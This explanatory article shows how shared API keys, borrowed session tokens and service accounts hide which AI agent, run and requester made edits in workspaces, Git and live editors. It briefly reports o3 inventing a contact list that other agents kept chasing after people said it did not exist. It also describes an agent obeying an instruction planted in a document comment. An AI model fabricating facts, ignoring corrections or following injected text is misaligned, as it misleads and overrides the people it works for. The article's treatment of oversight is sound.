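# Why shared API keys and anonymous service accounts make AI agents' actions untraceable in collaborative software

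## What decides whose name appears on a change?

Collaborative software such as Google Docs, Microsoft 365 and GitHub lets several people work on the same document, codebase, ticket or database record, and keeps a history of who changed what. People use this history to ask a colleague why a paragraph disappeared, to restore last week's text, or to satisfy an auditor. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions in other systems, now make changes there too. They often use a person's login or a key that several programs share, so the history shows the wrong name or a name that identifies nobody. This happens because of how online services have long decided which name to record, and has little to do with AI.

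Suppose a team of four people, including Ana, keeps its contracts, price lists and meeting notes in a shared workspace. Six agents draft text, update prices and fix formatting in these documents, and any of the four people can give any agent a task.

### One edit by one person

Ana corrects a delivery date in a contract, with no agent involved. In a typical web editor her edit goes through these steps:

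1. Ana logs in. She types a password or confirms the login on her phone, and the service matches what she presents to her account.
2. The service sends her browser a session token, a long random string that stands in for the login, so that she need not type the password again at every click.
3. She changes the date. Her browser sends the service a request that contains the document's identifier, the change and the session token.
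4. The service looks up the account that the token belongs to and checks whether that account may edit this document.
5. The service saves a new revision of the document with the time and the name on the account.
6. The service adds an entry to its audit log, with the account, the time, the action and the document.

The name on the revision comes from the token. The service receives a string of characters, finds the matching account and records that account's name, without observing who made the change. If Ana leaves her laptop unlocked and a colleague changes the date, the service receives the same token and records her name.

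NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for government systems. It describes the purpose of a login as establishing that a claimant is a subscriber the system already knows. The process shows that someone controls the "authenticators" for a digital identity, such as a password or a security device. Control of a password is good evidence of who is acting as long as only one person has it, but much weaker evidence once several programs hold a copy.

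### Credentials, accounts and principals

A credential is whatever a caller presents to prove which account it may use, such as Ana's password or her session token. Programs have credentials too, and they usually present them to a service's API (application programming interface), the part that accepts instructions from software.

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a fixed secret string that lets the program call a service, usually until someone revokes it. A developer copies the key into the program's settings, but any software that has the key can use it.

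OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without sharing the password. The person approves the program on a web page, and the program receives an OAuth token, which normally expires and covers only certain operations, or "scopes". Many services also let an administrator limit what a static key can do, so SC Media, a security trade publication, overstates the difference when it describes static keys as all-or-nothing. Expiry is a more reliable difference between the two. An ordinary OAuth token still identifies only one account, although some tokens can name both a person and the agent acting for them.

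An administrator can also create an account for software, such as a nightly backup job, rather than for a person. This is called a service account, and its name appears in records just as Ana's does.

A principal is any person, organisation or program that a system can identify and hold permissions for. Ana is a principal in her team's workspace. Each of the six agents becomes one only if someone gives it an identity that the workspace can recognise. Until then, the workspace has no identity record for the agent, even if the agent makes many edits.

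### Which account, what it may do, and who did it

Authentication determines which account a request comes from, and authorization determines what that account may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Under its *Authorization* (2026), a server returns a 401 error when authentication fails because a token is missing or invalid, and a 403 error when authorization fails because the token's permissions do not cover the request. If a program that may only read files tries to write one, it can expect a 403 and the name of the permission it lacks.

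Attribution means linking a recorded action to the agent that did it and the person it acted for. Services usually don't check that this is possible before they save a change; they accept any request with a valid token and sufficient permissions. SC Media gives the example of an agent that processes expense reports with a static key. Authentication and authorization both work, but the log shows only that the agent's service account called the expenses API, not whose expense report prompted the call.

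### Two records of the same edit

Ana's correction left a trace in both the version history and the audit log. The version history lists the document's past states, which its users can see and restore. The audit log is the administrators' record of who did what, when and to which object. Ana's colleagues may open the version history every week but may never have had access to the audit log.

In Google Drive the two records hold different information. Google's *Resource*, the reference page for file revisions, lists the time of a change and the last user to modify the revision. Google fills in the user only when someone signed in made the change, and the record has no field for an application. Administrators get more. According to Google's *Drive log events*, an entry in their log can include:

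- the "Actor", which is the email address of the user who performed the action;
- the name and ID of a third-party app;
- the network address, which may be only that of a proxy server;
- a field with the title "Impersonation", which is true when an app made the request on a user's behalf through domain-wide delegation, a setting that lets an approved app act as users across the organisation.

Google cautions that not every event carries every field.

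Even the Actor field can name someone who didn't take the logged action. Glean, a company whose search software indexes Workspace files, has to explain this to its customers because its service account must impersonate a Workspace user to read files, and Google logs that user as the actor. An employee can thus appear to have downloaded a document she never opened. An administrator can probably work out what happened by checking the impersonation and app fields. If an app edited a file by the same method, colleagues who had only the revision record could not work this out, because that record has no field for the app's name.

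The two records can also conflict. Google shows people from outside the organisation as anonymous in the administrators' log unless someone explicitly shared the document with them, while the revision record can name any signed-in user. On those definitions, an edit by a signed-in contractor who followed an open link could have a name in the revision record but not in the log. Google's *Drive Activity API . activity* documents another view of the same file activity, meant for programs. When an administrator acts on behalf of a user, that view identifies the user but not the administrator.

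Microsoft 365 sometimes has the opposite problem and logs software where people would expect a person, giving the user as "app@sharepoint". Druva, a backup company, passes on Microsoft's explanation that an application, instead of a user, presented the authentication to SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform. Dean_Gross (2018), in *Audit Log*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, reported that when a user created a group from Yammer, Outlook or Teams, the log gave app@sharepoint as the creator of the group's site. This was one customer's small test, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. Still, it fits the pattern of Ana's edit, because a person started the action but the log shows the application whose credential reached SharePoint.

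Microsoft's *Audit log detailed properties* lists a field for the application context alongside the user or service account, which gives an investigator some help. But the logs' wording can mislead. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* describes an event that covers continuous changes to a file by "the same person" for up to three hours, although a log that identifies callers by their accounts can only establish that the account was the same. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site also says that an "Accessed File" entry need not reflect a human action, since search crawlers and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, generate them too.

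### How an agent gets in

The way an agent connects to a workspace determines which credential the workspace receives. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, treats an agent that uses an outside service much like any other client application. The service has to identify the agent making the requests, the user behind it, or both.

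The most direct way for an agent to make a change is to call the workspace's API. A developer gives the agent a key or token, and the agent's software sends it with each request. The change appears under the name of the account that the key or token belongs to.

A connector adds a program between the agent and the workspace, and MCP has become the best-known way to build one. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers make data available through MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as MCP clients. An MCP server for the team's workspace might offer the agent a "search documents" tool and an "edit document" tool, and the language model chooses which to use and with what input. The protocol is widely used. In July 2026 its maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the main software kits were being downloaded close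 to half a billion times a month, though this isn't a count of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

A connector involves credentials in two places. The first is between the agent's application and a remote MCP server. Usually, the application sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points the application to an authorization server. The person approves access on a page in their browser, and the application receives a token. The application must then send a token with every HTTP request, but the person doesn't have to be present after approving. The Model Context Protocol specification makes this procedure optional, and it tells developers not to use it for servers that exchange messages directly with an application on the same machine. Those servers take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key in the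 computer's settings. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the protocol was originally designed for this local arrangement, with a single AI application talking to a local server process.

The MCP server presents the other credential to the workspace. For security, the specification forbids an MCP server to accept or pass along tokens meant for anyone else, so the server needs a separate credential for the workspace's own API. South observed in October 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardised this step and that developers often relied on custom solutions. A developer might store a separate token for each person or use a single service account's key for everybody. That choice determines which name appears in the version history, though people who read the history may not know that the developer made it.

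The July 2026 version of MCP adds the client's identity to each request. In the example on the Model Context Protocol blog, this is a program's name and version number, "my-app" and "1.0". This could help whoever runs the MCP server, but it doesn't identify the person who gave the instruction, and the workspace behind the server may never receive it.

An agent can also skip the API and operate a web browser, clicking and typing on pages as a person would. If Ana has already signed in to the workspace in that browser, the browser sends her session token with the agent's requests. The workspace uses the token to find Ana's account and checks her permissions, as it did when she corrected the delivery date. South warns that such agents bypass the authorization controls that services have built around their APIs.

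### The run that goes wrong

A team member tells an agent to shorten a supplier contract. That person is the requester, and the agent's work on the task, from instruction to finish, is one run. The agent removes some repetition, but it also deletes the clause that limits what the team must pay if it cancels an order.

Nobody notices the deletion until Friday, when one of Ana's colleagues opens the version history and finds the revision without the clause, the time of the change, and Ana's name. Ana doesn't remember making this edit. She may have asked for it in other words, an agent may have been working in her browser, or a connector may still hold a token that she approved months ago for another purpose. The team needs to know which of the six agents deleted the clause, in which run, and at whose request. The workspace saved the change on Tuesday afternoon without having to establish any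 of this, because it required only a valid credential and an account with permission to edit.

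## How do borrowed credentials and shared keys hide the agent?

The workspace put Ana's name on the revision that removed the cancellation clause because it received a credential for her account. If the team had connected the agent differently, the deletion would have appeared under another name. Suppose that Ben, one of Ana's colleagues, asked the drafting agent to shorten the supplier contract on Tuesday at 14:05, and the agent deleted the clause two minutes later. To explain the deletion, the team needs to identify the drafting agent, Ben as the requester, and the run that began at 14:05.

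If Ana had deleted the clause by hand, the audit log might contain this line:

```
Tue 14:07  user=ana  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

This is a simplified format, and real logs differ in their fields and wording.

### An agent with Ana's token

Ana set up the drafting agent. She created a token for her own account and pasted it into the agent's settings, and later the rest of the team began to use the agent too. When Ben gives it a task, its requests still carry Ana's token:

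```
Tue 14:07  user=ana  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

The line is identical to the one for an edit by hand. Ana's name appears in place of both the drafting agent's and Ben's, and nothing shows that an agent ran. According to South, services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf just as they would log the user's own action. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for Aurite AI, which builds controls for agents, go further in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* and claim that the two are indistinguishable "in every downstream log". That is too strong as a general rule. If Ana had approved the agent through OAuth instead of pasting in a token, a log like Google's could also have recorded the application's name. The team would then know that software made the change, but not who asked for it, or which agent acted if several run in the same application.

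### Six agents under one key

An administrator creates a service account called docs-bot, generates one API key for it and copies the key into the settings of all six agents. Now the deletion looks like this:

```
Tue 14:07  user=docs-bot  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

A reader can guess that software made the change, but can't tell which of the six agents sent the request, which of the four people asked for it, or which run it came from. A developer who had copied the key to test something would also leave the same line in the log.

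Some services also record which key a caller used, but that doesn't identify the agent when all six share one key. If nobody wrote down who is responsible for docs-bot, it is an anonymous service account, and the team may not know whom to ask for a list of the agents that use it.

### A connector with its own key

Here the team runs an MCP server between its AI applications and the workspace. Each person signs in to this connector, and the connector calls the workspace with the key of a single service account:

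```
Tue 14:07  user=docs-connector  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

This entry in the workspace's log is missing the same facts as the docs-bot entry. But the connector received Ben's token before it called the workspace, so it could have recorded his account, his application and the edit he requested. If it did, someone can match the entries in the two logs by time, or more reliably by a request number if both contain one. The workspace's log doesn't show whether the connector kept any records.

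Even a connector's good records may contain little information about the application that called it. MCP used to rely on dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself with a server and receive an identifier. South points out that registration open to anyone produces clients with no link to a developer, organisation or other accountable party. The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates the method, although some servers still support it.

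The connector could instead store a separate workspace token for each person. The log would then list Ben as the user, which correctly identifies the requester but still hides the agent and the run. The workspace might also record an application identifier, but it may identify the connector rather than the application that made the original request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes connectors that present one fixed identifier to the outside service for all applications.

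### An agent in Ana's browser

The facts have to change a little for a browser agent, because the person who starts one is usually the person whose browser it is. Suppose that Ana, and not Ben, asks an agent in her browser to tidy up the supplier folder, and the agent opens the contract and deletes the clause:

```
Tue 14:07  user=ana  client=Chrome/Windows  address=office  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
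```

Ana requested the change, so her name belongs in the line. But the line omits the agent and the run, so it would be the same if she had typed the change herself.

An administrator who doubts an entry will often check the network address and device type, but these extra fields can mislead further. A token pasted into an agent running in a data centre might produce an unfamiliar address, which could raise suspicion. However, an agent in Ana's own browser uses her computer, her network and the session she opened with her password, so every check suggests that Ana acted herself.

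### Missing names and false names

An entry under docs-bot doesn't show who made the change, but anyone who reads it can see that they have to look elsewhere. When the agent's change is logged under Ana's name, her colleague has no particular reason to look further. The inquiry therefore begins with Ana, who has to explain the deletion of a clause she never touched. She may find it hard to prove she didn't delete it, because the log is the obvious evidence and it lists her name.

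Recording an agent's edits under a person's name also casts doubt on the edits that person made. Once the team finds out that the drafting agent uses Ana's token, it can no longer assume that she made the edits logged under her name after she created the token. Ana might have trouble proving that she approved a price change herself. She could also blame the agent for her own mistake, and the log couldn't show which of them made it.

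A borrowed credential is usually worse than a shared key, even though its log entries look more complete. The agent's edits appear under an ordinary user's name, so the team may not discover the problem until that colleague denies making one. With a shared key, the team sees docs-bot on every line and knows that it has a problem.

### Measuring what a shared key hides

Research on anonymous communication offers a way to measure how well a shared key hides who acted. In the 1980s and 1990s, cryptographers designed networks that hide who sent a message, for example by collecting messages from several people and forwarding them in random order. The people who could have sent a given message form its "anonymity set". The holders of a shared key form a similar set for any action taken with it, although their anonymity is unintended.

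The simplest measure is the size of the set. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, objected that this ignores how likely each member is to be the sender, and proposed to use entropy instead:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that candidate i sent the message, and the sum runs over all candidates. They interpret the result, in bits, as the additional information an observer needs to identify the sender. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the probability in half.

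If ten agents hold a key and each is equally likely to have made a call, H is log₂(10), so the log entry lacks 3.32 bits of the information needed to identify the agent. For the six agents that share docs-bot's key, it lacks 2.58 bits. If each of the four people is also equally likely to have assigned the task, whichever agent carried it out, there are 24 possible combinations of agent and requester, and the entry lacks 4.58 bits of the information needed to identify both.

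Agents rarely use a key equally often. Suppose that one of the ten makes 70% of the calls and the other nine share the rest equally, with 3.33% each:

H = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(30) = 0.36 + 1.47 = 1.83 bits

This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2^1.83, or roughly 3.6, equally likely agents. Anyone who always blames the busiest agent will be wrong 30% of the time. The 30% figure assumes that each agent is as likely to have made the edit as any other call with the key. If the busiest agent mostly searches for documents and rarely edits them, its share of the calls greatly overstates the chance that it deleted a clause.

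Evidence can lower the entropy without ruling anyone out. In one of Serjantov and Danezis's examples, a message has three possible senders. An observer who learns the maximum number of relays a message can pass through still has three candidates, but their probabilities shift and the entropy falls from 1.56 to 1.5 bits. For the team, a comparable clue might be that Ben mostly uses the drafting agent.

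Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, arrived at a similar measure independently, but divided the entropy by its maximum for the same number of candidates:

d = H / log₂(N)

The degree of anonymity, d, runs from 0, when one candidate is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. The key with one busy agent scores 0.55. This scale is less useful to an investigator than the number of bits because it leaves out how many candidates there are. A key with two equally likely holders and a key with ten both score 1, although it is much harder to identify who acted among ten.

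*Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of privacy measures, reports the common objection that many unlikely candidates can keep entropy high even when an observer has almost certainly found the right one. *Waterfiling* (2016), a paper on the Tor anonymity network, gives a case in which the degree of anonymity is 0.6 although one sender is a strong suspect. An older measure by Reiter and Rubin, which Díaz and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by using 1 − p, where p is the probability of a particular candidate. For the busiest agent, this is 0.3, which matches the 30% risk of blaming that agent wrongly. Entropy estimates how much evidence the team still has to find, while 1 − p gives the risk of being wrong if the team acts on its best guess now.

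Neither measure can detect a false name, because both describe how uncertain the reader is, not whether the reader is right. When an agent uses Ana's credential, a colleague who trusts the log gives a probability of 1 that Ana acted. Both measures then come out at zero, just as they would if the log had identified the right party.

### Why a connector may not forward a token

The connector could seemingly keep Ben's name in the workspace's log by forwarding his token. Ben's application already holds a token for the workspace. It sends this token to the connector, which passes it on unchanged, and the workspace records Ben. The developer doesn't have to obtain or store a second credential.

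This is the forwarding that MCP forbids, and its developers call it "token passthrough". Model Context Protocol's guidance gives several reasons, of which two concern the audit trail:

- The connector may be unable to tell its callers apart. The workspace issued the token for its own use, and its contents may be unreadable to anyone else.
- The workspace's log may show a request from a different source with a different identity, when the connector actually sent it.

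The guidance concludes that both problems make incidents harder to investigate. In the example, an administrator would see a request from Ben and might never learn that a connector, let alone an agent, was involved.

The other reasons are about security. A connector may limit how many requests each user can make, and callers can get around such limits if the same token also works directly with the workspace. A thief with a stolen token could also extract data through a connector. And the workspace may rely on the connector to check the token when the connector hasn't done so.

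Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a connector to check that it is the intended recipient of each token, normally by looking for its own name in the token's "audience" field, and to reject tokens meant for other recipients. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July 2026 revision as turning lessons from past failures into firm requirements. These include "confused deputy" failures, where a program with broad permissions misuses them for someone who lacks them. However, the November 2025 revision had already banned connectors from accepting such tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

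The ban lets the connector and the workspace each identify its direct caller, but it doesn't specify whose account the connector should use for the workspace. The docs-connector arrangement follows the rule, yet its entry in the workspace's log contains less information about Ben than the forbidden method would have provided. A team can therefore follow the protocol's security rules and still be unable to tell from the workspace who asked for an edit.

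### Which agent acted, and who answers for it

In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a framework for these failures, written for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the party that authorised the agent's action.

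Causal attribution can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to pick out of complete records, or because there was no decisive step. Suppose the formatting agent moves the cancellation clause into an appendix of standard terms, and a day later the drafting agent, under instructions to shorten the contract, removes the appendix because the supplier's website has the same standard terms. Each action was reasonable given the information the agent had. A perfect log would identify both agents but wouldn't show that either was at fault. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and conclude that one can attribute such an outcome only to the participating agents together.

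Principal attribution fails when the organisation has found the agent but can't trace it to an accountable party. They list three ways in which this happens:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent acts through a service account that several principals share, or that has no link to any of them.
- **Multi-user agents.** The agent serves several people, and the organisation doesn't record which of them asked for each task.
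- **Identity-infrastructure gap.** The organisation's identity systems don't properly link agents to the people or bodies accountable for them.

The entry on multi-user agents matters most for a team that thinks giving its agent a separate account and key has solved the problem. With that setup, the drafting agent's actions would be logged under its own name, but any of the four people could have given it the task. Ben's name would appear only if some system recorded who requested each run. Agents in group chat channels make this situation common, and South found in 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by a team.

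The framework is less clear about shared keys. It treats them as a failure of principal attribution, which assumes that somebody has already identified the agent at fault. With six agents behind docs-bot, the workspace's log can't identify the agent either. The three routes also don't distinguish a false name from a missing one, although the authors recommend that agents not use the credentials of the people they work for.

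### What agents add to the problem of shared passwords

People shared passwords long before there were AI agents. If five clerks in a warehouse use one login for the stock system, any of them could have made a wrong entry. But the manager can check the shift schedule and ask the clerks what they remember, and no clerk can be at two computers at once.

Agents remove most of this help. The drafting agent can work on several tasks in separate runs at the same time, so even its name may not identify which run acted. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies of an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a copy may exist for only one task. By Friday, the run that deleted the clause has been over for three days, and there is nothing to examine unless some software saved a record of it.

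Agents are also harder to rule out than ordinary software. An administrator can read the code of a nightly backup job and confirm that it never edits contracts, because the job makes only the calls its programmers wrote. In an agent, a language model chooses the actions and writes the requests during the run, so the team can't rule out the formatting agent just because its job is formatting. If the agent has permission to edit contracts, it might have deleted the clause to improve the layout.

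The team may not even have a full list of the agents that could be responsible. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that anyone who can call an API can create an agent, often without telling an administrator. Someone may have copied docs-bot's key into a seventh agent for an experiment and forgotten about it. The entropy calculation above requires a known set of candidates, and the responsible agent might not be in that set.

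It can also be hard to tell what an agent was instructed to do. When a person clicks "Delete" in an ordinary program, their intent is fairly clear. South contrasts this with agents, which have to work out what a person wants from loose text, documents, images or a forwarded email thread. An agent may also treat a sentence in one of these as an instruction. If the supplier had left a comment in the contract asking for the cancellation terms to be removed, the drafting agent might have removed them while shortening the text. Ben would still be the requester, but the supplier's comment would have caused the deletion, and the team would need to know what the agent had read to discover this.

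Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An accurate log entry for the file would have listed Claude Sonnet as its creator, even though the error began with a message from o3.

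### Cancelling a key that everyone uses

By Friday afternoon the team wants to stop whichever agent deleted the clause. If all six use docs-bot's key, an administrator can revoke it, but this also stops the agent that updates prices and every other holder. Leaving the key active while the team investigates risks further deletions. Replacing the key doesn't solve the problem if the administrator gives all six agents the same new one. Revocation might at least reveal the forgotten seventh agent, when somebody complains that it has stopped working.

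Ana can revoke the token she pasted into the drafting agent and keep working in her browser if the service treats the two separately, but every agent that holds a copy of that token will stop. If the agent works in her browser, ending the session signs Ana out too, and the agent can resume once she signs back in. A connector can refuse requests from one person or application and continue to serve the rest, but only if it can tell them apart, and token passthrough removes that ability.

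Separate credentials would make it possible to stop a single agent. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, each agent's credential expires within minutes. The software also checks a "kill switch" before every action, so a stopped agent can't keep acting during the time left on its credential. The system was in private pilots in August 2026, and Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured results from the pilots.

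A shared key has one advantage in an emergency. Some agents start others to handle parts of a task, and Reid and colleagues warn that the new agents can keep running after someone stops the original. If they all depend on the same key, revoking it cuts them all off from the workspace, including any that nobody knew were running.

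## What does an unattributed edit do to version history?

Revoking a credential stops an agent from making more edits but leaves its existing edits in place. The team still has to find those edits and undo them without losing anyone else's work. The difficulty depends on how the software stores its history, which differs between code repositories and live document editors.

### Three identities in Git

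Git is the version control system behind GitHub and most other code-hosting services. People use it mainly for code, but it works for any text, so the team could keep its contracts there. Each saved change, called a commit, holds the new state of the files, a message, a link to the previous commit and two identities. According to Git's documentation, the author is the person who wrote the code and the committer is the person who put it into Git. If Ben emails Ana a correction and she adds it to the repository, Ben is the author and Ana is the committer.

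Git takes both names from settings on the computer where someone makes the commit. The reference page for these settings, also from Git, explains that the author and the committer can each have their own name and email address, and that environment variables can override all of them. A command option can also set the author of a single commit:

```
git commit --author="Ben <ben@example.com>" -m "Shorten supplier contract"
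```

Git doesn't check that the person named as a commit's author exists or wrote the change. According to Git's reference page, the name field holds a personal name only by convention, and authentication credentials belong in a different setting. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop will therefore usually produce commits in the developer's name, even if it has its own key for the server.

When someone "pushes" a commit, or uploads it to the shared repository, the server authenticates a third identity, the account used to push. The server may log that account, but the commit doesn't include it, so anyone who downloads the repository sees only the author and the committer. A commit could name Ben as author and Ana as committer even though an agent wrote it and pushed it with docs-bot's key. GitHub also matches the email address in a commit to a user account, so Ana's profile can appear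 beside a commit she has never seen.

Git can also add a digital signature to a commit when the user gives the option `-S`. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the commit hasn't changed since. The signature proves that whoever made it could use the private key. If Ana's key is unlocked on her laptop and an agent makes a signed commit there, the signature will be valid. The signature also covers the author's name, but that only shows that nobody changed the name after signing.

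### Operations and revisions in a live editor

A live editor such as Google Docs uses operations instead of commits. Each operation describes one small change, such as "insert these letters here" or "delete that character", and the editor sends it to everyone who has the document open. A busy afternoon of editing can produce thousands of operations.

In Yjs, an open-source library for building collaborative editors, each open copy of a document, called a replica, has an identifier, and every operation carries the identifier of the replica it came from. Yjs uses these identifiers to order operations consistently and avoid applying one twice. They don't identify people, so if Ana opens a document in two browser tabs, her edits carry two different identifiers. If an agent works in one of those tabs, its edits carry the same identifier as the ones she makes there. To show an author's name, the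 application has to keep its own record of which account opened which replica.

A history of single letters would be hard to read, so the editor groups operations into revisions, usually by time. This can discard names that the editor had recorded. Suppose Ana corrects a date at 14:06, the drafting agent deletes the cancellation clause at 14:07 and Ben fixes a spelling mistake at 14:09, and the editor saves all of this as one revision. If the record holds only the last user to modify a revision, as Google's does, it would list only Ben, even if the agent had its own account. An editor can avoid this problem by storing the account with each operation, which also lets it colour the text by author.

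### Finding the edits of one faulty run

Suppose that during the week Ana makes 25 edits to the team's documents. The six agents make 15 edits each, in three runs of five, so the history contains 115 edits. Only the five edits from Tuesday's run are faulty. The team found the missing clause by reading the contract, but the other four faulty edits may be much harder to spot, such as a payment period changed from 30 days to 60. So the team searches the history by name.

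| What the records contain | Name to search for | Edits found | Good edits among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key for all six agents | docs-bot | 90 | 85 |
| Ana's token, used by the faulty agent | ana | 40 | 35 |
| A separate name for each agent | drafting-agent | 15 | 10 |
| A name for the agent and for the run | drafting-agent, run of Tuesday 14:05 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, the other five agents have their own accounts. If all six used Ana's token, the search would return all 115 edits.

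At two minutes per edit, checking the edits made with the shared key takes the team three hours, and a record of the run cuts this to ten minutes. Searching for Ana's name returns 40 edits, fewer than searching for docs-bot, but 25 of them are her own, and only a team that already knew about the borrowed token would try that search.

The team could skip the search and restore the last version from before the run, which most version histories make easy. This removes every later edit, whoever made it. If the faulty edits were numbers 36 to 40 of the 115, restoring the version after edit 35 would also remove 75 good ones.

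### Why undoing the right five edits may still fail

Even with a perfect record of the run, the team may not be able to simply take its edits out. Say the contract had 14 clauses, with cancellation terms in clause 9 and payment terms in clause 12, and the run made these changes:

1. It deleted clause 9.
2. It renumbered clauses 10 to 14 as 9 to 13.
3. It updated the references between clauses to match.
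4. It shortened the definition of "order value".
5. It merged two paragraphs about delivery into one.

`git revert` creates a new commit that undoes the faulty one but leaves it in the history. The team would start with the fifth edit and work backwards, because the third edit depends on the second. But on Wednesday the price agent changed the delivery period in the merged paragraph. When Git tries to replace that paragraph with the two original ones, the text no longer matches what the faulty commit left there, so Git reports a conflict. A person then has to decide how the new delivery period fits into the old paragraphs.

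A revert can also introduce an error without causing a conflict that would alert the team. On Thursday, Ben added a sentence on late fees elsewhere in the contract. It says "as set out in clause 11" because the payment terms were in clause 11 by then. Reverting the run moves them back to clause 12, so Ben's sentence now refers to the wrong clause. Git reports no conflict because the run never touched the line Ben's sentence is on.

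To undo the run safely, the team has to check later edits that may depend on it and know who made them. Ben can explain what he meant by clause 11, but if the sentence had come from an agent behind docs-bot, the team might not know whom to ask. It may be easier to leave the run in place and repair the damage with new edits, for example by restoring the cancellation terms as a new clause 14. The team still needs the list of five edits to know what to repair.

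### Undo by origin

In a live editor, knowing who made each edit matters within seconds because undo depends on it. A user who presses Ctrl+Z expects to reverse their own last change. *How is UndoManager being used?*, a question on the Yjs forum, describes how undo can remove someone else's change instead. One user inserts X, another inserts Y, and Y disappears when the first user presses undo. In another thread, *Avoiding y-prosemirror "undo"*, a developer reports that anyone could undo anyone's changes in a text editor connected to Yjs.

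Yjs' *Y.UndoManager*, the documentation for the library's undo feature, describes a remedy. Every change to the shared document has an "origin", a label that the application can set and that is otherwise empty. An undo manager keeps a list of changes to reverse, and the developer can restrict it to certain origins. By default it tracks local changes that have no origin, so the complaints on the forum probably reflect how those applications were set up, or an older version. An application could create a separate undo list for one run:

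```
const undoRun = new Y.UndoManager(contract,
  { trackedOrigins: new Set(['drafting-agent/tue-1405']) })

doc.transact(() => contract.delete(812, 240),
  'drafting-agent/tue-1405')
```

The first command sets up the list, and the second deletes 240 characters with the run as the origin. Calling `undoRun.undo()` restores the characters without changing Ana's edits.

This works only if each writer has a different label. If all six agents use the origin "agent", undo reverses whichever of them edited last. An agent in Ana's browser is harder to separate because it types into the same page as she does, so the editor would normally give both writers' changes the same origin. When Ana presses Ctrl+Z to remove a typo, she might instead restore a paragraph that the agent had just deleted. She might also reverse both changes at once, since Yjs by default merges changes less than 500 milliseconds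 apart into one undo step. A developer's example in *UndoManager with external updates* uses the replica's identifier as the origin, which distinguishes two open copies of a document but not two writers in the same copy.

Undoing changes by origin can also discard later edits. *Is there a way to change elements in the undo/redo logs?* comes from the developer of a drawing application that tracked the right user's changes but still lost another user's work. User A creates a shape, user B rotates it, and A presses undo and then redo. The shape comes back without B's rotation.

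Undo by origin wouldn't help the team on Friday either, because Yjs keeps the origin only in the memory of one open copy of the document. It doesn't save the origin with the document or send it to other copies, and the undo list disappears when the page closes. An application can reverse a run three days later only if it has stored the run's name itself.

### Approving your own change

Many teams don't let people approve their own changes, so that a second person reads each one. On GitHub, someone proposes a set of commits in a pull request, reviewers approve it or ask for changes, and a repository can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges it into the shared version. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but it identifies the author by account, so the rule is reliable only when the account correctly shows who made the change.

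Suppose that the drafting agent uses Ana's token, so its pull requests appear under her account. If Ana asks the agent to change a contract and then tries to approve the result, GitHub correctly blocks her approval, although it has no record that an agent was involved. If Ben asks for the change instead, Ana is still listed as the author, so Ben can approve work that he requested. The token may also allow the agent to approve other people's pull requests, and each approval would count as a review by Ana.

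Suppose Ana asks an agent to edit a contract, and edits must be approved from an account other than the author's. If the agent uses a shared key, the history lists docs-bot as the author, so Ana can approve the edit and the contract changes without a second person having read it. If the agent has its own account, the history correctly names it as the author, but Ana can still approve the edit. If the agent borrows Ana's token, the history lists her as the author and the rule blocks her approval. The rule therefore needs to check who requested the change as well as which account made it.

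GitHub does take the requester into account for its own agent, Copilot. During the agent's public preview, in repositories that required approvals, people couldn't approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. GitHub later let requesters approve, but without counting their approval toward the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still has this rule, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub can enforce it because people give Copilot the task through GitHub. If Ben types his request into a separate chat application and the agent there opens a pull request through its own account, GitHub has no record that he requested it and can't exclude his approval.

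According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), Copilot can now push changes to an existing pull request. Previously, it opened a new pull request on top of the existing one. This complicates the rule against counting a requester's approval, which concerns pull requests that Copilot creates. If Ana has Copilot rewrite half of Ben's pull request, Ben remains the author, and the rule's wording doesn't clearly prevent Ana's approval from counting.

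The other change lets Copilot's approval count toward the number a pull request requires. The option, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a human's. In a repository that requires one approval, Ana could open a pull request with an agent's work under her name, get Copilot's approval and merge it. The history would show an author and a reviewer even if no person had read the change.

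### Labels in commit messages

Since Git has no field for an agent, developers have adopted a convention for the commit message. A trailer is a line at the end of the message with a label and a value:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

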